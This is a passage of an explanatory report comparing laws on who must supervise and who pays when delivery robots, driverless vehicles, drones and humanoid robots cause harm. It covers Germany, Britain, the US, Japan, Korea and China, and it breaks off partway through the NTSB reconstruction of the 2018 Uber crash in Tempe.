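Cities in Iowa could not easily fill this gap. They can ban robots from places where they would be a hazard, but they cannot add licences, registration or other restrictions that are inconsistent with state law. Texas gives its cities a little more freedom. For example, they can lower the speed limit for robots on pavements from 10 miles per hour to 7.

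Ten miles per hour is fast for a pavement. A robot at that speed would travel nearly 14 metres before stopping if it had the hospital meal robot's brakes and a remote supervisor who took two seconds to see a problem and apply them. The Texas chapter sets no weight limit. Iowa allows robots of up to 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms) excluding cargo, but limits them to 6 miles per hour on pavements. A robot of that weight at the Texas speed would have about 2,500 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice that of the cyclist in the earlier comparison.

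A human agent can't prevent a collision at such a speed, so the robot has to detect pedestrians itself. Both states require the robot to give way to pedestrians and to have brakes that bring it to a controlled stop, but neither state's law sets a test of whether the robot can detect them.

The penalties are small. In Iowa, a company that runs a robot without the required marker or brakes faces a fine of $100 to $1,000 for each violation. The Texas chapter contains no penalty of its own, and the state's general fine for traffic offences is at most $200. Insurance may influence companies more, because insurers have their own reasons to ask who is watching the robots. Texas requires liability cover of at least $100,000 and Iowa at least $500,000.

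### Notice in Japan and certification in South Korea

Japan gives legal duties to both the company that uses a robot on pavements and the person who controls it remotely. An amendment to the Road Traffic Act has allowed "remotely operated small vehicles" on pavements since April 2023. They may travel at up to 6 kilometres per hour and must have an emergency stop device. The company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before using one, so that the authorities know who is responsible for the robot before anyone gets hurt. The commission can instruct the company to correct problems. The person who controls the robot must do so without endangering others.

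South Korean law mainly regulates the robot itself. Since November 2023, the Intelligent Robots Act has allowed outdoor robots on pavements if they have passed a safety certification, which covers features such as speed, remote control and emergency stopping. The robots may weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel at up to 15 kilometres per hour, and the business that runs them must insure them. Traffic law also makes anyone who operates or manages such a robot personally responsible for handling its controls correctly and not endangering others, with a small fine for breaches.

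Certification requires someone outside the company to test whether the stop button works, which the Texas law does not. The test can't show whether anyone will be there to press the button. To address that, a law has to set out the supervisor's job in more detail, as Germany's law on driverless cars does.

### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021 Germany opened its public roads to driverless vehicles, within areas that the authorities approve. The current Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) as amended in May 2026, gives part of the driver's legal role to a "technical supervisor". The supervisor must be a natural person (a human being, not a company) who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres.

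The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time, because the Act requires it to drive without permanent monitoring. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line. The process would then go roughly like this:

1. The vehicle puts itself in a minimal risk condition. It stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights.
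2. It suggests a manoeuvre to the supervisor, such as driving round the van, and sends her the data she needs to judge it.
3. She approves the manoeuvre if the data let her assess the situation and it would not endanger traffic.
4. The vehicle carries it out.

The supervisor must also switch off the autonomous driving function as soon as the vehicle signals the need, and assess its reports on its own condition. If the vehicle goes into a minimal risk condition, she must contact the passengers immediately. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must make itself safe. It must also make itself safe if it loses the radio link.

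The Waymo car in Austin prompted its remote agent to confirm whether a school bus with active signals was present. In Germany, the vehicle would have to suggest the manoeuvre, so the supervisor would be approving a drive past the bus. She could still make the same mistake, but she would be neglecting a duty the law gives to her personally.

Each duty that German law lists for the supervisor begins with something the vehicle does, such as sending a signal or stopping. She has no express duty to discover a fault that the vehicle has not detected. The law therefore makes her answerable for how she responds to the vehicle. One person can do this for several vehicles, and the provisions that define her role set no maximum number.

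### The keeper, the manufacturer and the records

The Act also gives duties to the vehicle's keeper and its manufacturer. The keeper, usually the company that runs the vehicle, must maintain its systems and guarantee that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. If the supervisor doesn't turn up for work, the keeper has therefore failed in its own duty. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle from hackers and offer training to the people who run it.

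Before a vehicle can operate in an area, the keeper must show the authorities that somebody can deactivate it there at any time. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that sets out the detailed rules, also requires the keeper to submit the supervisor's criminal record certificate and driving records.

The ordinance also covers the problem that the hospital had with its meal robot. Anyone who changes a driverless vehicle after its approval needs permission from the Federal Motor Transport Authority before using the change. If an unapproved change means that the vehicle no longer meets the conditions of its approval, the authority must withdraw the approval. An appeal does not suspend the withdrawal, so the vehicles stay off the road during the appeal, which is a much heavier penalty for a company with a large fleet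 than a thousand-dollar fine.

The keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including the software version, the transmission delay, the times when somebody approved a manoeuvre, and any commands sent to the vehicle from outside. Someone with a legal claim after an accident can demand the data needed to pursue it. Under a rule like this, the mother of the girl in Xiangyang would have had a right to the relevant parts of the robot's operating log. The authorities can also obtain the supervisor's name and qualifications, but the data that an injured person can demand do not include the supervisor's name.

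According to *Autonomes Fahren* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, the supervisor is personally liable for damages only if she breached her duties intentionally or negligently. The law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault in an accident unless he proves otherwise, but it makes no such presumption about the supervisor. Since 2025 a separate ordinance has covered people who steer a vehicle remotely, so German law distinguishes supervising from remote driving, a distinction that would have been useful in the Tempe case.

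According to the briefing, Germany had few vehicles of this kind on its roads in May 2026, although many cities were testing them in public transport. Nobody yet knows how well the rules will work when one supervisor oversees fifty vehicles at a busy time.

### Britain names two companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main duties on companies. Under the Act, a vehicle drives autonomously only if no individual is controlling it, or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. If a car is safe only while somebody watches, ready to take over, the law doesn't treat it as self-driving, and that person is still its driver.

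Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. An "operator" in this Act is an organisation, and one company can hold both roles. A person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself.

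This roughly matches the division between a manufacturer and a deployer. If a driverless taxi misreads a red light, the authorities would start with the company responsible for its driving. If it breaks down in a tunnel and nobody answers the passengers for half an hour, they would start with the licensed operator. If a remote agent answers a question wrongly, both companies could be involved, because one designed the question and the other employed the agent.

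The government can fine these companies, order them to fix a problem, and suspend or withdraw their authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold it, and individual managers can go to prison for this. That partly answers the common objection to naming a company as responsible, which is that a company can't be imprisoned. It is fairer to punish a manager who hides a bad test result than whoever was on duty when the car crashed, because the manager acted deliberately.

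The Act leaves the details of the operator's licence, including the staffing it will require, to later regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Until the regulations are complete, a British operator's duties are hard to compare with those of a German supervisor.

### From the drone pilot to the drone company

American drone law initially placed responsibility on an individual, the pilot. Since 2016, federal rules known as Part 107 have required a certified "remote pilot in command" for commercial flights by small drones. The National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains that the pilot is responsible for complying with the rules and normally has to keep the drone in sight. He can fly only one drone at a time without a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can take away his certificate, and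 in 2024 Congress raised the maximum fine for unsafe or unauthorised drone flights to $75,000 per violation.

Part 107 works well for a photographer with one drone, because he can see it and bring it down and everybody knows who he is, but it works poorly for a company that delivers parcels across a city with dozens of drones that no pilot can see.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The organisation operating the drones would be responsible for safety management, maintenance and oversight, according to the National Law Review. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the organisation would need FAA approval for the area where it flies, and its drones would have to take off from places with controlled access. Controlled access would keep strangers away from the drones on the ground, as it does with robots in a factory.

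The proposal would still require the company to appoint a human operations supervisor. The Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA's description of this person as "directly responsible for and the final authority" over the safe operation of all the company's drones. The job is closer to a factory manager's than to a pilot's. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) lists the supervisor's duties as overall safety, compliance and the adequacy of staff training. Employees called flight coordinators would have a separate role in the flights.

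The operations supervisor is easy to identify, but she may be at home asleep when a drone drifts towards a school playground, so she can't be expected to notice it or bring it down. She can fairly be held responsible for whether the flight coordinator on duty knew how to bring it down and had time to watch it. The final rule would be clearer if it separated her duty from the coordinator's.

Part 108 was still not law in early December 2026. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the FAA reopened part of the proposal for comment in January and sent a draft of the final rule to the White House for review in July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the draft was still under review on 3 December, shortly before the rule's deadline. Part 108 would leave Part 107 in place, so the photographer would still be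 responsible for his own drone.

### China's guidelines and Hong Kong's gap

These American, German and British laws each cover a particular kind of machine, and none covers a humanoid that performs at a mall. Texas's law on delivery robots applies only to machines built mainly to carry cargo. It would not cover a humanoid dancing on a pavement in Austin, and it probably would not cover a general-purpose humanoid carrying a parcel.

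*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that the existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are not enough for robots that run on modern AI. It describes an "alarming policy vacuum" and recommends compulsory testing and certification, and clearer rules on liability. "Vacuum" is too strong for Europe, where the Machinery Regulation sets detailed requirements for how manufacturers design robots, but it fairly describes the rules on who must stand beside a dancing humanoid robot and stop it if necessary.

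China has more reason than most countries to write such rules. In February 2026 it published its first governance guidelines for humanoid robots and a system of standards, according to The Standard. They cover the whole industry, from components to uses, but guidelines are not binding by themselves. A system of standards is mainly a plan for which standards to write, so it doesn't require a mall to put up a barrier either.

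Chinese national standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with the prefix GB/T are recommendations that become binding only if a law, a permit or a contract adopts them. Standards for new technologies usually start as recommendations. Even a mandatory technical standard would mostly cover how manufacturers build a humanoid, and would not determine whether the mall, the rental firm or the operator is responsible for a show.

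China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, does bind the mall, because it requires anyone who manages a shopping centre or other public venue, or organises a public event, to take reasonable care of people's safety there. This duty is general and covers wet floors as well as robots. Under the trial in a Beijing development zone, the venue must also provide a safety officer for shows. If that rule had been national, a safety officer would have stood between the children and the robot in Xiangyang.

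Hong Kong had no specific law on robots as of April 2026. The government's technology bureau told The Standard that projects have to follow the rules of their own sector, and gave robots under the Department of Health or the Development Bureau as examples. A robot dog in a public place doesn't obviously belong to any sector. Nicholas Chan, who represents the legal profession in the legislature, said that responsibility for an accident could fall on the operator, the programmer or the manufacturer, but warned against too much regulation. Francis Fong, whose foot a robot had stepped on, wants rules that depend on a robot's power, speed and autonomy.

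Fong's idea would avoid the need for a separate law for each kind of machine. A small robot that moves at walking pace might need only a name and telephone number on its side, while a humanoid that kicks would need a trained operator and a barrier. Chan was concerned about holding back the technology, but these requirements would do little to slow it.

### An individual or a company?

The table compares six of these designs. In Germany and under the proposed drone rule, the company and an individual have separate duties. In Britain, companies hold both named roles.

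| Law | Who is named | What a human must be able to do | Machines per person | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, delivery robots | Company | Monitor or control the robot | No limit | Small traffic fine |
| Iowa, delivery robots | Company | Monitor the robot and take control remotely | No limit | Misdemeanour fines |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | Individual supervisor, plus keeper and manufacturer | Deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres | No limit in the definition of the role | Loss of approval; damages if the supervisor was at fault |
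| Britain, driverless vehicles | Authorised company and licensed operator | Left largely to regulations | Left to regulations | Fines, loss of authorisation; prison for hiding safety information |
| US drones, Part 107 | Individual pilot | See the drone and control it | One without a waiver | Fines, loss of certificate |
| US drones, Part 108 (proposed) | Company, with a named operations supervisor | Take charge of overall safety and training | Intended for fleets | Fines, loss of approval |

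Suppose a supervisor is looking after 30 pavement robots. One knocks a man over and keeps pushing against him. An alert appears on her screen, but she doesn't read it for 90 seconds because she is busy with two other robots that have stopped on a tram line.

If the law names only the supervisor, a prosecutor can show that she received an alert and did nothing. She loses her job, and the next evening somebody else supervises the same 30 robots. The supervisor couldn't have hired a colleague or reprogrammed the robots to back away from anything they hit. The company could have done both, and it has the money to compensate the man. A law that names the company gives it a reason to make those changes.

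Now suppose she had only four robots and no other alerts, and was watching football on her phone. The company had trained her well and given her plenty of time. It could perhaps have checked on her more often, but she was the only person who could have helped the man within seconds. A personal duty gives her a reason to watch the robots instead of the football. It may also help her refuse to supervise 30 robots, because she can tell her manager that she would be breaking the law. This works only if the company can't replace her with someone who will agree.

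An individual is also easier to check in advance than a company. Germany can check a supervisor's driving record before she starts, but no one can tell much from a company's good record about the person it hired last week. A duty that belongs only to a company can also go undone because no particular employee has to do it. If five employees share a control room and none is assigned particular robots, each may assume that somebody else has seen the alert.

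*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposes changing the German rule so that a company can serve as the technical supervisor, with clearly assigned roles inside it. Bitkom argues that this would make it more practical to divide the work and easier to run larger fleets. Its members have a commercial interest in both, but a fleet that runs all night does need several supervisors in turn, and the work may suit a team better than one person.

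A company could solve much of that problem more simply with a shift log of which employee was covering which vehicles and when. German law already requires the keeper to guarantee that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks, so the company is already accountable. Bitkom's proposal would mainly remove the requirement for a particular person.

The law should name both the company and the individual, and give them different duties. The company should answer for the robot's design or its choice of robot, and for staffing, training and records. The individual should answer for how she handles the alerts that reach her, and she needs the authority to stop any robot and to refuse more robots than she can handle. Germany comes closest to this, and Japan has a simpler version for much slower machines.

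Even the German law, which requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data for each vehicle, does not require a record of how many other vehicles its supervisor was covering at the time. A court would need that number to distinguish the woman supervising 30 robots from the one who was watching football. A delivery company in Texas could start recording it immediately, since its software must already track which robots appear on which screen.

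## Who pays when a robot causes harm?

Suppose the man the pavement robot knocked over broke his hip. If the law names the delivery company as the robot's operator, he knows where to send his hospital bill, but he still needs a legal ground for making the company pay it. The possible grounds differ mainly in what he has to prove, and most of the evidence is on the company's computers.

### Negligence

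To prove negligence, he must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his injury. The supervisor left an alert unread for 90 seconds, which may look careless, but he first has to find out that there was an alert, when it appeared and what else she was dealing with. He also has to show that the delay made a difference. If his hip broke when he hit the ground, a faster response would not have prevented the break, and her delay would matter only for any harm the robot did to him afterwards.

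He could also argue that the company was careless to give her 30 robots, or that the manufacturer was careless in designing them. Negligence by the manufacturer is particularly hard to prove if the robot learns or receives updates, because it depends on what its engineers could have foreseen. They can reply that nobody programmed the robot to keep pushing. An update may also have replaced the software before his expert examines it. The product liability lawyer whose article appeared on Mondaq expects claimants to need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact version of the AI model running at the time.

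### The employer's liability

The supervisor probably can't afford to pay for a broken hip, but in most legal systems an employer is liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. The man must still prove that an employee was careless, but he may not need to know which one. That could help Trudy Perez, whose lawyers don't know the name of the Starship employee they have sued.

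A claim against a company for its employee's mistake is of little use when the robot was moving by itself and no human did anything wrong, because the law does not treat a robot as an employee. As robots need less human help, fewer accidents will involve an employee's mistake. The claim may also fail if an independent contractor was operating the robot, since companies are generally less liable for contractors than for employees.

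### A defective product

Under the EU's strict product liability rules, which date from 1985, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. These rules suit products that stay the same after they leave the factory, and the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), adapts them to products that change.

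Under EU product liability law, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. If a manufacturer builds another company's defective AI model into a robot, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer, which is useful because many humanoids come from China. A company that makes robots for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so Starship could not escape product liability in Europe by arguing that it had supplied only a delivery service.

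A court must also consider how a robot's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that gives a product the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that results. The directive requires the manufacturer to pay whether or not it is to blame, so it is compatible with Matthias's argument that blaming a manufacturer for such behaviour is unfair.

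The directive also changes who pays for a bad update, like the one that made the hospital's meal robot squeeze past people. Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it first supplied the robot. The new directive removes this defence for software that the manufacturer controls, including updates.

### Getting the evidence

The visitor with the broken wrist still has to prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. This may include documents that the manufacturer has to compile for the purpose. The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

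- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The visitor shows that the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A missing log counts if the law requires the robot to keep one.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction hurt her during ordinary use.
- Proving the defect would be excessively difficult despite the disclosure, for instance because of the technology's complexity, and she shows that a defect is likely.

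The court can also presume that the defect caused the injury, for example when the injury is typical of that defect. The claimant does not have to explain how the robot's neural network works. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, perhaps with a log showing that the robot had stopped and the claimant walked into it.

The manufacturer also keeps one defence that resembles Matthias's responsibility gap. It does not have to pay if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, even if the company's own engineers did not have it. The defence should fail for the meal robot, because simple testing would have revealed the fault. Member states can exclude this defence for particular types of product.

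The directive helps much less when the complaint is against the deployer. If a robot had no defect but injured a visitor because the hospital put it in an overcrowded corridor, the visitor would have to prove negligence under national law.

### Old robots and late laws

The directive covers only products that companies first supply or put into service in the EU after 9 December 2026. If the hospital's robot dates from 2025, the 1985 rules probably apply to it even if the dangerous update arrives in 2027. A substantial modification can make an old machine legally new, but the Machinery Regulation does not count an update that the manufacturer planned as a substantial modification. Two identical robots in the same corridor could therefore come under different rules. Claims normally expire ten years after the manufacturer first supplies a product, so the old rules will matter until about the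 end of 2036.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most look likely to be late. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Another 12 countries had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least three of the 27 member states. In early December, Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

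The delay matters because injured people normally cannot use a directive to claim against a private company until it has been written into national law. Someone hurt by a new robot in a country that is late may have to rely on the old rules.

The German law's evidence rules go further than the directive's, because a court can order third parties as well as the defendant to disclose evidence. A&O Shearman gives suppliers, service providers and market surveillance authorities as examples. A visitor who sues the manufacturer in Germany might therefore obtain the hospital's records too. A third party can refuse to reveal trade secrets. The court can penalise an unjustified refusal, but a third party's failure to disclose does not create a presumption that the robot was defective.

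### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

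The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

After some members of the European Parliament called for the proposal to be revived, the Commission defended its decision to withdraw it, Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quoted a Green member as arguing, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". An exploding charger is a defective product, so her comparison supports the directive that the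 EU has already adopted better than the one it dropped. The withdrawn proposal would have mattered more when somebody carelessly used a robot that had no defect.

Without it, an injured person can get evidence more easily when suing a manufacturer than when suing a deployer. That gives lawyers a reason to look for a defect even when the more likely cause is a badly trained operator or an overworked supervisor.

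### Robots as a service in American courts

Under American law, a manufacturer can traditionally be held strictly liable for a defective product, while a service provider is liable only for negligence. A company that places a robot at a customer's site, monitors it remotely and keeps updating it is arguably providing both a product and a service.

The Foley Hoag article in The Legal 500 reports that courts are increasingly willing to apply product liability to software and AI. It cites a Miami jury's $329 million verdict in August 2025 over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Los Angeles jury's decision in March 2026 that Meta was liable for $6 million over the design of its algorithm, and Waymo's recall of nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026. These examples suggest where courts are heading, but they don't settle how courts would treat a rented robot, because Tesla had sold the car,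 the Meta case did not involve a physical machine, and Waymo's recall was not a court ruling. Foley Hoag also advises robotics companies on this risk, so it has a reason to emphasise it.

If a court treats the robot as a product, the injured person can bring any of three claims. She can show that her particular robot departed from its design, for instance because a sensor was miswired. She can show that the company failed to warn people adequately, although a bystander will rarely have read a warning in the manual. Or she can argue that the design itself was defective. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is hard to answer for a humanoid robot because few consumers have encountered one. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer design was feasible.

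The lawyer on Mondaq asks what counts as the "design" when a robot's behaviour changes after the sale. A claimant could respond by challenging the decision to sell a robot that could learn without fixed limits. The claimant could propose, as the safer alternative, a maximum speed near people that the robot's learning cannot raise.

### The keeper pays

In some countries, people injured by cars can get compensation more easily. In Germany, the keeper of a motor vehicle is generally liable for the harm it causes even if nobody was at fault. The injured person has to identify the keeper and show that the vehicle caused the injury while in operation. She doesn't need to know the software version or hire an expert on neural networks, so it matters little whether the vehicle learns or was recently updated.

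According to the Bundestag's research service, keeper liability leaves no gap in the protection of accident victims as cars become automated. Germany has extended this liability to electric scooters. It had exempted vehicles with a top speed of 20 kilometres per hour or less, and people hit by a scooter often couldn't identify the rider or prove that he was at fault, especially if the scooter was rented. The reform passed its last parliamentary stage on 25 September 2026 and lets victims claim from the rental company, Sozialticker reports in *Neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter* (2026).

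A rented robot creates the same difficulty as a rented scooter. When the parcel company Hermes tested Starship's delivery robots in Hamburg in 2016 and 2017, the authorities classed the robot as a motor vehicle, according to the German economics ministry's case study, *Delivery Robot Hamburg*. An injured pedestrian still might not have a claim against the keeper, because the robots move at about walking pace and could fall under the exemption for slow vehicles, unless a special rule for autonomous vehicles overrode it. Traffic law is even less likely to apply to a humanoid robot dancing indoors.

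Lawmakers could extend keeper liability to all robots that work among the public. The main objection is that a keeper such as a hospital would have to pay for faults in software it cannot inspect. But the hospital chose to put the robot among its visitors, it can buy insurance, and it can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which would be much harder for an injured visitor to do.

### What insurance covers so far

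Liability insurance usually helps an injured person only after she has shown that the policyholder is liable. It ensures that there is money to compensate her, which matters when the policyholder is a small rental firm that owns little besides two robots.

Robot insurance is still new. On 17 April 2026 the insurer PICC made what Legal Daily, citing other media, called China's first payout under an insurance policy for robots with AI. A robot from a Shanghai rental platform had tipped over during use, and PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan (about $900). The newspaper mentions the payout while discussing damage to rental equipment and reports no injuries, so the payout is not a precedent for compensating an injured bystander. Other payouts under this type of policy followed, but most of the rental firms the newspaper interviewed didn't know how to buy one.

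An employee of a Chinese insurer, whom Yicai calls Wang Yan (a pseudonym), said her company sells cover for injuries to third parties. She described these products as immature, partly because it is hard to decide who was at fault and how much the damage is worth. The lawyer Luo Sikai added that insurers have almost no past claims from which to calculate a premium. Each new generation of robots also differs from the last, and manufacturers may not want to share their data.

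There may also be gaps between insurance policies. According to the Mondaq article, a manufacturer's policy may not have been written for a machine that changes its behaviour after the sale, and most insurance against cyberattacks excludes bodily injury. If a hacker made a home robot hit a guest, each insurer might say the other's policy should cover the injury.

A compensation fund could help when nobody is liable or the liable company is bankrupt. The EU directive allows member states to set one up, preferably without public money. In a non-binding resolution, the German parliament has asked its government to consider a privately financed fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

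### A kick in a Chinese mall

Suppose a mall in China rents a humanoid robot for an opening show, and it kicks a six-year-old. Medical bills and other losses come to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). Luo told Yicai that fault-based liability applies to such accidents, so the family has to work out who did what wrong.

If the operator pressed the wrong button, the family would normally claim from the rental firm that sent him. The law professor Zhang Li told Legal Daily that such a firm supplies the operation and technical service as well as the machine. Under Article 1191 of the Civil Code, an employer is liable for harm its staff cause while doing their work. The firm can recover the money from the operator only if he acted intentionally or with gross negligence, so he would not have to pay for an ordinary slip. If the mall had rented the robot without an operator and one of its own employees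 had pressed the button, the same article would apparently make the mall liable as the employer.

Zhang would hold the mall mainly liable for a bad floor or a missing barrier. If the operator caused the injury directly and the mall failed to prevent it, Luo's account of the Xiangyang case suggests the mall would have "supplementary" liability, which roughly means covering what the rental firm could not pay, up to a share that matches the mall's own failure. If the rental firm could pay only 60,000 yuan, the mall might have to pay some or all of the other 40,000, and could then try to recover it from the firm.

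The manufacturer would pay for a defect or an inadequate warning, though Luo thinks it owes nothing without evidence of a defect. A robot that cannot stop mid-kick when a child approaches may well be defective, but the child's family would need technical evidence to show it.

An accident may also have several causes. Xu Ying, a partner at a Beijing law firm, gave Legal Daily an example in which the robot was unstable, the rental firm had not tested it at the site, and the organiser had not kept the crowd back. A court would divide the loss according to each party's fault and its part in causing the harm. If it could not determine the shares, it might divide the loss equally, or make each party liable for the whole amount and let them settle the shares among themselves. If three parties each owe an equal share of 100,000 yuan and the rental firm is bankrupt, the family could lose 33,333 yuan.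 If each party is liable for the whole amount, the family can collect all of it from the mall. A court might also reduce the total if the parents had been careless, as one did in the Chaozhou serving robot case.

### The worker and the bystander

If the robot had kicked one of the mall's cleaners during her shift, her claim would usually have been easier. Workers' compensation rules differ between countries, but she would typically have to show only that she was hurt because of her work, so whether an update changed the robot's behaviour would not matter. In the United States, workers' compensation typically covers treatment and part of lost wages, but not pain and suffering.

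A child hit by the same kick has no such insurance. The family may receive more than the cleaner, because a court can award money for pain and suffering, but only if they can prove their case and afford to wait. The cleaner can often take the standard payment and also sue the manufacturer.

Perez may be in the same position, since she was at work in the parking garage when the Starship robot hit her. If she qualifies for workers' compensation, she would receive it regardless of why the robot reversed. A student hit in the same way could rely only on a lawsuit and perhaps her own health insurance.

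Injured workers can get compensation more easily than injured bystanders, though bystanders have the stronger case for it. A worker has probably had some training, and her employer controls the site, whereas a bystander has neither protection. Keeper liability backed by compulsory insurance would give bystanders something close to what workers already have. If small delivery robots really do injure few people, their premiums need not be high.

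### Would insurance make a named person unnecessary?

With automatic insurance, the family in Xiangyang would not have had to wait nine months while the organisations involved disagreed. This is a good argument for insurance, and one could argue that if an insurer paid every injured person promptly, nobody would need to be named as accountable for the robot. But insurance covers only what happens after the kick.

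Suppose one robot show in a thousand injures a child, and each injury costs 150,000 yuan, the amount the Xiangyang family asked for. The expected cost is 150 yuan per show. Suppose also that a safety officer costs 300 yuan per show and would prevent every injury. A rental firm that considers only its costs would buy insurance and not hire the officer. Over 10,000 shows, the insurer would compensate the families of ten children for lost teeth or stitches that the officer would have prevented.

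Insurance can pay for the harm a robot causes, but it can't stop an accident in progress or correct the fault behind it. When a robot keeps pushing against a man on the pavement, he needs somebody to stop it. Unless somebody also has a duty to find out why it kept pushing, the company's other robots may do the same the next day.

Insurers could make prevention worthwhile by charging more for a show without a safety officer, or by refusing to cover it. They might also require a log of who operated each robot. The rental firm would then need a named person to get insurance. Wang told Yicai that her company has no clear standards yet and mostly negotiates the terms with each customer.

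## Can the named person be blamed for what they could not prevent?

An insurer that requires a named robot operator knows whom to check, but the rental firm also gains someone to blame. An operator might press stop as soon as a child approaches, yet the robot could still finish its kick and hurt the child if its software can't interrupt the routine. The operator could then be blamed for an injury he couldn't prevent, because the video would show him holding the controller.

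The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people near automated systems are often blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and this person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the operator was there when the machine failed and everyone can see what he did, whereas the designers made their decisions years earlier in an office.

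### The people at the controls

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the accident began with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it.

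In 2009 an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the aircraft stall. The nose rose so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

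Certification makes people more likely to be blamed for failures they could not prevent. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it gives that much time but the situation is too confusing for the pilot to handle, then by that standard only the pilot has failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of a fault except their patients' pain, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the cause. This suggests that unfair blame falls mostly on people who had some information and control, but not enough of either.

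Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, and she relies on a few famous accidents and their headlines. These show that this kind of blame occurs, but not how often. She also accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover. They had some responsibility, and she objects only to how much of it they bore.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, the city where a delivery robot later knocked over Trudy Perez. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's own data:

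- At 5.6 seconds, the radar detected Herzberg and the system classed her as a vehicle.
- Between 5.2 and 2.7 seconds, it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other".
- At 2.6 seconds, it classed her as a bicycle, and then predicted that she would travel along the next lane.
- At 1.2 seconds, it recognised that a collision was imminent, and deliberately held back from braking for one second.
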